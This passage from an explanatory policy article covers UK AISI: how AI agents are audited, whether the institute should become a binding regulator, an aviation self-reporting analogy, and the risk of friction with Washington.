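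Auditors also need a standard to audit against, and none exists for AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on evaluating agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the final booking may find nothing wrong even though the agent made a serious mistake while making it. The auditor would have to read every step, and there is no agreed procedure for doing that. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, which could begin to provide one.

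These arrangements do not settle what government testers are for. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that their mission is unclear if the labs are also supposed to run internal evaluations and hire outside firms. One answer is that only a government can combine test results with secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. Another is that only a government can have a duty to report its conclusions to the public, although CAISI's silence since the summer weakens that argument in the United States.

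### Should UK AISI become a regulator?

The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but more than a year later there was no bill. In December 2025, the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* called for one and proposed UK AISI as the regulator because of its technical expertise. The piece also called for the regulator to enforce a ban on developing superintelligence, which goes much further than compulsory testing.

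On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. His position in April was that regulators should deal with most AI where people use it, and that the institute's role was to supply evidence.

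Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew. The principles Burnham set out at the end of November said he wanted independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but announced no power to compel them.

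The main argument for turning the institute into a regulator is that Britain has few people who can get the best out of a frontier model, and a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group as the institute. Regulatory powers would also give labs a stronger reason to cooperate than goodwill does.

Opponents worry that if UK AISI could fine labs, the labs' lawyers would join the conversation and their engineers would say less. At present a lab loses nothing by admitting a weakness that the institute finds. The institute's red team passes its findings to the companies, which "try to fix it, report something back to us", Xander Davies told The New York Times. Researchers who joined the institute to publish might also dislike enforcement. A regulator also answers to Parliament more formally than the institute has so far. In September, Byrne complained in *Business and Trade Committee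 meeting* (2026) that his committee's July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

Aviation has a way round the first of these problems. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration wanted pilots to report their own mistakes, but pilots were wary of telling the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no such power, began collecting the reports instead, and still does. Britain could similarly let UK AISI run the tests and give another body the powers to demand access and to punish. The labs would still know that a serious finding might reach the regulator, so the testers would need clear rules about what they must pass on.

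The fear that regulation would cost the institute the labs' cooperation deserves less weight after September, when it lost access to Mythos 5.1 without having regulated anyone. The greater risk is probably the reaction in Washington. Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" in the same week that the request to the labs became public. The American government already wants to test its companies' models first, and it could treat a British licensing law as a reason to stop sharing them. British law could not overrule that decision.
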